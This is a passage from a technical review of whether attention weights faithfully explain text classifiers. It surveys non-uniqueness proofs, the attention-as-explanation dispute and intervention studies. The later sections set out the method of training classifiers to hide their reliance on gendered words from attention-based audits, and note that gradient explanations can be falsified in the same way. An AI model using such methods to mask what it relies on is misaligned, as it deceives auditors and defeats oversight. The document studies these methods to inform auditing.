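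However, two sets of weights that give the same output on one text can differ in how much the classifier relies on a word. Suppose the vectors have only one entry, with the value −1 for "she", 0 for "practices" and +1 for "medicine". Weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 give an output of 0, and so do weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. If "he" has the value +1 and the weights stay the same, replacing "she" with "he" raises the output to 0.60 with the first set but only to 0.02 with the second, so the smaller weight here does mean less reliance. Non-uniqueness therefore shows that several highlightings are compatible with the same output, but it does not show that a word with a small weight has a large influence.

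### Attempts to make the weights unique

Brunner and colleagues proposed a remedy called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that lies in the null space, and so cannot affect the output, and keeps the part at right angles to it. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two became less similar as texts grew longer. The large weights on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) similarly reports that, for BERT on several language tasks, effective attention gives little weight to [SEP] and punctuation, though this is not true of [CLS], and gives more prominence to features relevant to the task.

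Effective attention can be negative, and it need not add up to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, consider this a serious fault, because people find shares easier to interpret. They accept that ordinary weights are not unique, but they propose a different projection, "efficient attention", which keeps the sum at 1. They also offer a proof that its values are never negative. The example with values of −1, 0 and +1 shows that this proof is wrong:

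| | "she" | "practices" | "medicine" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Effective attention | 0.485 | 0 | −0.485 | 0 |
| Efficient attention | 0.818 | 0.333 | −0.152 | 1 |

All three rows give the same output, −0.97, and efficient attention is negative for "medicine". The error is in the step from $n$ tokens to $n + 1$. Naim and Asher eliminate one token and apply the result for $n$ tokens to the others, but that result requires the weights to add up to 1, and the remaining weights no longer do.

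The projection still gives the uniqueness they need, since any two sets of weights with the same output have the same efficient attention. They argue that an explanation should support statements of the form "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different", which is impossible while many sets of weights give the same prediction. An auditor needs a different statement, about what would happen if the text contained "he". Neither projection measures what a word contributes to the output. In the table, "practices" has an efficient attention of 0.333 although its vector is zero and adds nothing, and "medicine" has an effective attention of −0.485 although it adds only +0.01.

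In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the original proof ignores how a network produces its weights. Alternative weights matter only if the network's scoring step can produce them. In self-attention, the network multiplies queries by keys to compute a table of scores for all pairs of positions. If each query and key has 64 entries, the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most 64. Many alternative sets of weights would need a table of higher rank.

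To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews, took a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternatives to the original weights for each one. Every alternative gave the same output as the original weights, but none was reachable. However, they generated the alternatives from random combinations, and random tables almost always have the highest possible rank. The test therefore shows that reachable alternatives are rarer than the first proof suggests, but it doesn't rule them out. Bhardwaj and colleagues agree that the weights can still be non-unique.

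Their limit also applies to the whole table, whereas a prediction from [CLS] uses only one row of the last layer's table. A single row has a rank of at most 1, so the limit rules out nothing if the keys can change independently of the values. In the simplest classifiers they can't, because the same vector determines both a word's attention score and what it adds to the sum. If those vectors are fixed, only the query can change, which allows far fewer alternatives.

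Bhardwaj and colleagues also redesigned the network to make its weights easier to identify, mainly by lengthening the value vectors from 64 entries to 512. This did not reduce accuracy. On the film reviews, with keys of 64 entries, the new design was 87.7% accurate and the standard one was 80.3% accurate. But unique weights are not necessarily faithful explanations, because the redesigned network can still give a word a large vector and a small weight, and can still mix information between words.

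Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studied networks made only of single-head attention layers. In almost all such networks, the outputs on all possible inputs determine how every layer scores pairs of tokens, and therefore the attention weights on every text. The output on a single text can still be consistent with more than one set of weights. The result is of little help to an auditor who has the model, because the auditor can already read the weights and needs to know what they indicate about the model's reliance on particular words.

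Attention weights are non-unique when different weights would give the same output from the same vectors. Deceptive training, by contrast, changes the vectors. It adds a penalty that lowers the attention on impermissible tokens without removing the classifier's reliance on them. Training can then enlarge the vector for "she" or move information about gender into the vectors of neighbouring words. Either change can happen in texts of 64 tokens or fewer, and even if no other weights would have given the same output with the old vectors. An auditor could therefore have proof that a classifier's weights are unique on every text, see a weight of 0.01 on "she", and still find that replacing "she" with "he" changes the prediction.

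## Tests of attention in models that nobody tried to manipulate

A word can have a small attention weight and still strongly influence a classifier's prediction, but the mathematics does not show how often this happens in ordinary classifiers. Researchers began testing this in 2019, mostly on BiLSTM networks trained only to predict the right label, and their results started a long dispute over whether attention is an explanation. The weights were a fairly good guide to the words' influence in classifiers that do not mix information between words before applying attention, but often a poor one in classifiers that do.

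### Attention against other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM networks for several tasks, including judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. The other used leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that measures how much the output changes when one word is deleted.

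To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. The table gives average scores for four tasks, with a range where the averages for the two labels differ. The last column is for a simpler classifier that processes each word's embedding separately, so no vector contains information about other words.

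| Task | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | No mixing, attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

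A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings order about 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Without mixing, they agree on about 83% of pairs for film reviews.

Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their order is close to random, and this lowers tau even if the rankings agree on the important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out usually agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention, even though the same unimportant words affect that comparison. They could not rule out that attention ranks the right few words at the top. That would not help an auditor much, because an auditor wants to know about "she" wherever it falls in the ranking.

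They also did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of what a model relies on. Leave-one-out can miss a model's reliance on a word when other words carry the same information. For example, if a biography contains both "she" and "her", deleting one may not change the prediction.

### Changing the weights after training

In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network's vectors and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large weight, but shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

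They then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights close to this maximum. In the review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", but the prediction stayed the same. The alternative weights in these networks often looked different to a reader, which the proofs of non-uniqueness had not established.

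The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words are nearly decisive. When it predicted no diabetes, changing them had little effect.

### Removing items until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

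Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports the common view that items with higher weights matter more. But the effects were often almost equal, even when the two items' weights differed by 0.4. In networks that weight whole sentences, neither removal changed the label in about 84% to 90% of texts, although these networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence often appears in several sentences, any one of which is enough.

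They therefore removed items one by one, starting with the highest weight, until the label changed. If attention identifies what the decision depends on, no other order should change the label much sooner. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. With two labels and a linear output layer, this gradient is proportional to the item's label score.

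The gradient order usually did better than the attention order in networks that mix information. In every such network, it needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often helped a little more, as expected if a contribution is the product of a weight and a label score.

Serrano and Smith also varied how much of the surrounding text each word's vector could draw on. When a recurrent network read the whole text, they often had to remove a large share of the tokens, sometimes from texts hundreds of tokens long. They needed fewer removals when each vector could draw only on close neighbours, and far fewer when it could draw on no other words. Without that mixing, attention was as good a guide as the gradient, or better. This agrees with what Jain and Wallace found independently with a different method.

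### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing, but not the experiments with replaced weights. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights freely for each text, whereas a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce the replacement weights. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. An average film review has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same prediction.

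They proposed four tests of their own. In the simplest, they trained the same networks with equal weights on all words. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and has a maximum of 1. The networks scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights on AG News, 0.934 and 0.942 on the baseball and hockey posts, and 0.706 and 0.775 on diabetes.

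Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks after concluding that these tasks could not settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a reasonable criticism of the earlier experiments. But a developer could still display highlights from a classifier that would do just as well with equal attention weights, and an auditor could not tell this from the highlights.

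They next trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much this alone changed the attention weights. On single sentences from film reviews, the weights were similar across networks. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied widely, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are less surprising. Retraining a classifier on the same data can therefore produce quite different highlights. Each set of highlights might still be faithful to its own network if the networks rely on different words, but this test cannot show whether they do.

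### Whether the weights help a simpler model

The third test is the best evidence in favour of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them in a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler model. The table gives its F1 scores with four sets of weights, and the last row uses weights from a network trained to have unusual attention.

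| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the ordinary BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four tasks, so the BiLSTM's weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. However, the test does not show that the BiLSTM relies on those words. In an occupation classifier, a large weight on "surgery" would help a simpler model recognise surgeons whether or not the original classifier also relied on "she".

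### A network trained to have different attention

For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network that answered their own first objection, because it computed its unusual weights itself, with one set of parameters for all texts. Starting from an ordinary base network $b$, they trained an adversary $a$ to minimise this loss on each text $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big)$$

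TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' label probabilities. With two labels, it is simply the difference in the probability of either one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's attention weights are from the base network's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \log \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

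The subtracted term is large when the adversary puts weight on words that the base network almost ignores. Subtracting it rewards the adversary for doing so, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The next table shows the best adversaries whose weights differed from the base network's by at least 0.4 on average, on the scale that ends at 0.69.

| Task | F1, base network | F1, adversary | Mean difference in probability | Divergence of weights |
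|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Some of the difference in predicted probability comes from training a second network. The film-review adversary's predictions differed from the base network's by 0.011 even when training did not reward different attention. Training its attention weights to diverge from the base network's by 0.405 increased that difference by only 0.003.

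Larger changes lowered scores on some tasks. For diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. For film reviews, a network whose weights had almost no overlap with the originals (a divergence of 0.691) still scored 0.885, slightly more than the 0.879 for equal weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that adversarial attention weights are harder to find than the earlier experiments suggested, and that the simpler model performed poorly when given them. On film reviews, that model had an F1 of 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights, although the adversary itself had an F1 of 0.905. Anaemia was the exception, but there the adversary's weights had changed less.

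The adversary classified reviews as well as an ordinary network did, even though the words it attended to most were poor predictors on their own. The most likely reason is that its BiLSTM had carried information from other words into those positions. Attention weights can therefore become less informative without making predictions worse, which is what someone would need to hide a classifier's reliance on "she". However, the loss rewards any departure from the base network's attention weights rather than targeting particular words.

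### What each side concedes

Jain and Wallace concede that a network's own attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the weights they found, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. They also limit their conclusion mainly to networks with recurrent layers. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their trained adversaries support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They say this should make anyone looking for one true, faithful account of a prediction cautious.

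After these concessions, the two teams largely agree about the results but disagree about what an explanation has to do. If it only has to be plausible, a second set of highlights doesn't count against the first, and the right test is to ask people, which neither team did. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it makes sense to demand exclusivity, because when a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights do not show how the input led to the output.

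An audit needs a faithful explanation, so defending attention as one plausible explanation among several doesn't help. The objection that alternative attention weights were chosen freely, not computed by a network, is more relevant because an auditor sees computed weights. But that objection doesn't apply to the trained adversaries, whose weights are also computed by a network.

### Why attention fails in recurrent networks

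Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offered an explanation for the earlier results. Training a classifier does not require the vector at a word's position to keep information about that word. A BiLSTM can spread the evidence for a label over the whole text, so that even the vectors at neutral words favour that label.

The deciding number is $z = \sum_t \alpha_t (w \cdot h_t)$, where the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. If every word has the same label score, $w \cdot h_t = s$, then $z$ equals $s$ however the network distributes the weights, so shuffling them cannot change the prediction.

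In ordinary BiLSTM networks, the vector for a single word can come fairly close to predicting the label by itself on some tasks. Tutek and Šnajder passed each word's vector through the output layer on its own, as if it had all the attention. In AG News texts that the network classified correctly, a single word gave the correct label an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would mean that the word favoured neither label. On film reviews, the average was only 0.625. If many words' vectors each carry information about the label, that would also explain why Serrano and Smith had to remove so many tokens before a decision changed.

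To counter the spreading, Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty that keeps each vector $h_t$ close to the embedding $e_t$ of its own word, in a text of $T$ words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_t \|h_t - e_t\|^2$$

On film reviews, the penalty lowered F1 only from 88.3% to 87.1%. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones after training lowered F1 by 56.2 points with the penalty, compared with 10.0 without it. Simply attaching the embedding to each vector only increased that drop from 10.0 to 10.2 points, presumably because the network could still use the rest of the vector.

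The penalty makes the output depend on the weights, which is necessary for the weights to explain anything. But the words with the largest weights may not be the ones the prediction relies on, because even without any mixing, a word can have a small weight and a large label score. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof. In preliminary tests with three recurrent layers instead of one, the ordinary network lost only 1.2 points when its weights were made equal, while the network with the penalty lost 7.6.

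Their definition of faithfulness is also unsuitable for an audit. They call attention faithful if most of it falls on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the decision. By that standard, if an occupation classifier relied on "she" and gave it a large weight, its attention would be unfaithful, because the reader would judge "she" irrelevant. Their definition is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

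### Informative vectors and informative words

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later reached a more favourable result in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* by testing vectors instead of words. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They collected the vector with the largest attention weight from every text, then the vector with the second largest, and so on. They then estimated each group's mutual information with the network's output and checked whether it fell as the attention weights fell.

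Wen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.92 for BiLSTM networks with additive attention, which puts a small layer before the dot product. Across all the networks they tested, the average was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. These figures use a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top ranks, so they are not comparable with Jain and Wallace's values. Wen and colleagues also found that the order of the attention weights means little when the weights are nearly equal.

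The two studies are compatible. If the vector at "practices" contains information about "she", it may be very informative about the output and its large weight may be justified, even though highlighting the word "practices" misleads the reader. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to the input words.

Wen and colleagues also applied their test to adversaries trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. The correlation fell by no more than 0.09 on any task, even though the attention weights had changed substantially. They take this as a sign that attention is robust. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because two classifiers can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights and both do well on the test. They may rely on different words, or use the same words in different ways, and the test cannot show which.

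### Intervention studies in 2026

Attention weights remain a common tool for debugging, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), but more studies now change part of a model and record the effect. Several have found large mismatches between attention weights and these effects in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer that processes a sequence of numbers from number theory. It uses activation patching, which replaces the model's internal values at one position and records how the output changes. Position 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head reported. Position 11 was one of the two positions that received the most attention, but it was not among the ten with the largest effects. Attention favoured prime-numbered positions, which did matter most,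 but it did not correctly indicate which primes had the largest effects.

An influential input received almost no attention in a model that nobody had trained to hide it, which is the mismatch that matters for an audit. However, the attention figure comes from one head, and another head may have given the input more weight.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention instead of the input. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24% where they checked. Performance did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, the larger LLaMA model may have got worse, and the effects in OPT roughly cancelled out.

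Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their vectors contain rather than how much attention they receive. The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. The average attention weight in OPT rose by 16%, but only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds. They also verified the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while the behaviour they measured involved much longer distances.

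A smaller study found a similar result. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message given to a language model whose behaviour had broken down. The message that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only effective one received less. Messages with more surprising wording received more attention. The attention comparison covers only 36 matched cases and one layer, so it is at most a further example.

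Other studies find that attention does track influence. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives a reason to expect this in models that process images and text. The attention weight multiplies what each part of the image adds to the text's representation, so weights pooled over layers and heads can help predict the effect of removing that part. The effect also depends on the size and direction of the vector being multiplied, as it does for words.

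Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, tested a network that predicts patients' next measurements from recent ones. Masking the three variables with the largest attention weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while masking the three with the smallest weights changed it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful, which is credible because the network computes each variable's vector from that variable alone before applying attention. But removing an item with a weight near zero will do little unless its vector is very large, so the test partly guarantees this contrast. Comparing the attention ranking with another ranking, as Serrano and Smith did, would have been a more demanding test.

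### Faithful in one condition and not in another

Speech research offers the clearest case for testing each use separately. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) studied a detector of fake speech that handles replayed recordings and synthetic voices. It has six groups of acoustic measurements, and attention weights show how much each group draws on thirteen layers of a large speech network. Won removed the layers from the attention mechanism one at a time and checked whether removing those with the largest weights raised the error rate most.

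For replayed recordings, the correlation was +0.62 (p = 0.03), as expected if the weights are faithful. For synthetic voices it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which gives no evidence that they are. Won points out that, with only thirteen layers, this negative correlation is not evidence of a reversed relationship either. Neighbouring layers also carry similar information and may make up for a missing one, so some real effects could have gone undetected.

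Won then removed the attention mechanism's entire contribution. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic voices. The weights therefore tracked importance in the condition where the detector benefited from the attention mechanism. In both conditions, the pattern of weights hardly changed when Won resampled the data, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, so stable weights are not necessarily faithful to how the detector works.

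These weights apply to layers of a network, not to words, and the study covers a single detector, so the correlations can't be used to estimate how often occupation classifiers have faithful attention. They show that one trained model can pass a test of faithfulness on one kind of input and fail it on another. The diabetes classifier had already shown a similar difference between its two labels.

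An auditor should therefore test attention on the classifier under review, and again whenever the developer retrains it. Each occupation needs a separate test, because a good result for professors would not justify trusting the attention weights for surgeons. One way to test is to swap the gendered words in many biographies and check whether the predicted probability changes most where those words had the most attention. But the auditor will then already know from the swaps whether the predictions rely on the gendered words, so the attention weights add little except as a guess about biographies the auditor has not tested.

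## A training experiment: lowering attention on gendered words while keeping their use

In the classifiers discussed so far, some influential words happened to have small attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues tried to produce this mismatch deliberately, for words they chose in advance. They then checked whether the resulting classifiers still did better than classifiers that had never seen those words.

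Pruthi and colleagues posted the study in September 2019, around the same time as Wiegreffe and Pinter's work on adversaries, which did not target particular words. The version of the study published in July 2020 also includes the task closest to hiring, distinguishing physicians from surgeons.

### The penalty

An ordinary classifier learns by minimising a task loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability. Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty for attention on impermissible tokens:

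$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log(1 - A) \qquad\qquad A = \sum_t \alpha_t m_t$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is impermissible and 0 otherwise, so $A$ is the share of attention on impermissible tokens in one text. The attention mass is the average of $A$ over all texts, in percent. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pruthi and colleagues tried values of 0.1 and 1, and 0 gives ordinary training.

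With $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty is 4.61 when $A$ is 0.99, 0.69 when $A$ is 0.50, and 0.01 when $A$ is 0.01. The usual task loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, so the penalty and the task loss are on the same scale. Putting half the attention on impermissible tokens therefore raises the total loss as much as lowering the correct label's probability from 1 to 0.50. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, it raises the loss only as much as lowering that probability from 1 to 0.93.

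The logarithm matters when the attention on the listed words starts out high. During training, the pressure on a word's attention score $u_t$ depends on how fast the objective changes with that score. For an impermissible token, the penalty contributes:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_t}\big[-\lambda \log(1-A)\big] = \lambda\,\alpha_t$$

The pressure is therefore strongest on the listed words with the most attention, and it fades as their weights approach zero. A simpler penalty of $\lambda A$ would contribute $\lambda\,\alpha_t(1-A)$, which is nearly zero when $A$ is close to 1. In one of the tasks below, an ordinary classifier puts 99.2% of its attention on pronouns, so the simpler penalty would start out about 125 times weaker.

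The penalty does not measure how much the network relies on gendered words. The task loss still rewards the network for using "she" whenever the word helps predict the label, so training can lower the word's attention weight while keeping its influence on the prediction.

A developer who mistook attention on a word for reliance on it might also add the penalty in good faith, to make a classifier fairer. The classifier could still use gendered words as much as before.

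BERT has many heads, so Pruthi and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty. With $A_h$ for the share of attention that head $h$ puts on impermissible tokens, and $|H|$ for the number of heads, they are:

$$\text{mean:}\;\; -\frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h} \log(1-A_h) \qquad\qquad \text{maximum:}\;\; -\lambda\, \min_{h}\, \log(1-A_h)$$

The maximum version penalises only the head with the most attention on the listed words, because that head has the smallest logarithm. Suppose one of 12 heads puts 0.90 of its attention on "she" and the other 11 put none there. With $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty is 0.19 in the mean version and 2.30 in the maximum version. Pruthi and colleagues included the maximum version because an auditor might check the heads one by one.

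They also restricted BERT's self-attention so that impermissible tokens and ordinary words could not attend to each other. [CLS] could attend to every token, but no other token could attend to [CLS]. This stopped information about "she" from moving into the vectors of ordinary words, as it can in a BiLSTM.

Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the experiment and learned from the original team that the penalty covered only the last of BERT's 12 layers. In the first eleven layers, [CLS] could attend to "she" without penalty. The low attention figures for BERT therefore cover only the last layer's 12 heads, out of 144 in the model, and an auditor who looked at the earlier layers might have seen something quite different.

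### Choosing a checkpoint

Pruthi and colleagues evaluated the classifier after every epoch, which is one pass through the training texts. From the versions, called checkpoints, whose accuracy was within 2% of the ordinary classifier's, they chose the one with the lowest attention mass. They used a development set to choose the checkpoint and separate test texts to measure it.

This rule suits the experiment because a developer who wanted to mislead an auditor would choose checkpoints in much the same way. But it also partly explains why the losses of accuracy were small. In the occupation task, classifiers that never saw the gendered words were only 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so a checkpoint could lose most of that advantage and still fall within the rule's tolerance. The evidence that the chosen checkpoints still used the gendered words is therefore their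 accuracy on the test texts, rather than the fact that they met the rule.

### Telling physicians from surgeons

De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that a classifier might use gender to separate otherwise similar occupations with very different shares of women, such as physicians and surgeons. Pruthi and colleagues took biographies for these two occupations from Bias in Bios, using 17,629 for training, 2,519 for development and 5,037 for testing.

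They then strengthened the link between gender and occupation by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, give the shares before any such cut: women are 49.5% of the physicians and 15% of the surgeons. Applying the cut to those shares gives:

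$$\text{physicians: } \frac{49.5}{49.5 + 5.05} \approx 90.7\% \text{ women} \qquad\qquad \text{surgeons: } \frac{1.5}{1.5 + 85} \approx 1.7\% \text{ women}$$

After the cut, a rule that used only gender, labeling every woman a physician and every man a surgeon, would correctly label 91% of the physicians and 98% of the surgeons. The two labels occur in a ratio of 68 to 32. If physicians are the larger class, the rule would be right 93% of the time overall.

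The table gives the original results, which Habacker and colleagues report beside their own. For classifiers that saw the gendered words, each cell shows accuracy followed by attention mass.

| Classifier | Anonymised baseline, accuracy | No penalty | $\lambda$ = 0.1 | $\lambda$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on embeddings | 93.8% | 96.3%, 51.4% | 96.2%, 4.6% | 96.2%, 1.3% |
| BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% | 96.7%, under 0.01% |
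| BERT, mean over heads | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.001% | 97.2%, under 0.001% |
| BERT, maximum over heads | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.1%, under 0.001% | 97.4%, under 0.001% |

In the BiLSTM, the weaker penalty reduced the attention mass on gendered words from 50.3% to 0.08% and left accuracy at 96.4%. If attention were spread equally over a biography of 70 tokens, each token would receive 1.4%. All the gendered words together received far less, so they would look colourless in a text highlighted by attention.

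The classifier with attention directly on the embeddings kept the most attention on the gendered words, 4.6% with the weaker penalty and 1.3% with the stronger one. This may be because a word in that design can influence the prediction only through its own attention weight, so the weight can't fall to zero.

Without a penalty, BERT's attention mass on gendered words averaged 13.9% across its heads, but it was 99.7% in the head with the most. The other eleven heads averaged only about 6%.

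These classifiers took little effort to train. Pruthi and colleagues told the replication team they had not tuned any settings. In the replication, one training run on the occupation task took about an hour for the BiLSTM and three hours for BERT.

### Why the accuracy points to reliance

The penalised BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy, while a BiLSTM that Pruthi and colleagues trained on anonymised biographies, with the gendered words neutralised, reached only 93.3%. The penalty supplies no information about anyone's occupation, so the penalised model most likely gets the extra 3.1 points from the gendered words.

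Replacing "she" with proxies would not explain the penalised classifier's accuracy, because the anonymised baseline had the same proxies available and still scored 3.1 points lower. On 5,037 test biographies, that gap is about 156 correct labels, too many to attribute to chance in which biographies were in the test set.

One weakness in the argument is that an anonymised baseline shows what one kind of network achieved without the gendered words, not the best that any network could achieve. BERT reached 95.0% without them, so the penalised BiLSTM was only 1.4 points ahead of the best anonymised classifier in the study. Better training might also have brought the BiLSTM baseline closer to the penalised model.

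The gap is also an overall result, so it doesn't identify any biography in which the gendered words decided the label. It also gives little indication of how many there were, and there could be many more than 156. Gender alone gives the right label about 93% of the time in this dataset, so in most biographies the pronouns and the rest of the text indicate the same occupation. A classifier could rely heavily on "she" in those biographies without getting any more of them right.

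Overall accuracy also barely changes when such a classifier mislabels the people it would harm most. If surgeons are the smaller class, only about 28 test biographies describe female surgeons. Labelling all of them "physician" would lower accuracy by less than 0.6 points.

Pruthi and colleagues did not report a swap test on the penalised classifiers. The accuracy gap is good evidence that these classifiers relied on gendered words somewhere, but a swap test would have been easy to run and would have given better evidence.

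The tenfold cut limits how far the experiment's results apply to real hiring data. On the full dataset, comparing accuracies with the anonymised baselines would have revealed almost no reliance on gender, even though De-Arteaga and colleagues' swap test found it. An auditor can treat a clear accuracy gap as a sign of reliance, but can't conclude from the lack of a gap that the classifier ignores gender.

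Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) manipulated gradient-based explanations on two other tasks and compared the classifiers' predictions. The original and manipulated classifiers gave the same label to 99% of the texts in one task and 98% in the other.

Wang and colleagues also used the physician and surgeon task, with the same tenfold cut. They merged BERT with a second network that has large gradients on chosen words but hardly affects the output. Accuracy fell from 95.85% to 95.53%, while the share of biographies in which the gradient method ranked the first word as most important rose from 5.75% to 97.4%. A developer can therefore falsify gradient-based explanations, as well as attention-based ones, with almost no loss of accuracy.

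### Tasks that make the listed words indispensable

The study's other classification tasks are less like hiring, but two of them provide stronger evidence of reliance on the listed words because those words matter so much in them.

The first task is to identify a person's gender from their Wikipedia biography. Pruthi and colleagues assigned the labels from the pronouns alone and left out biographies with no gendered pronouns or with both kinds, so the pronouns are enough to get every label right. They trained on 9,017 biographies and tested on 1,127.

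In the second task, the classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. Pruthi and colleagues added the opening sentence of a randomly chosen Wikipedia page to each review and marked every word of the review as impermissible. The Wikipedia sentence is unrelated to the film, so a classifier that ignored the review could only guess.

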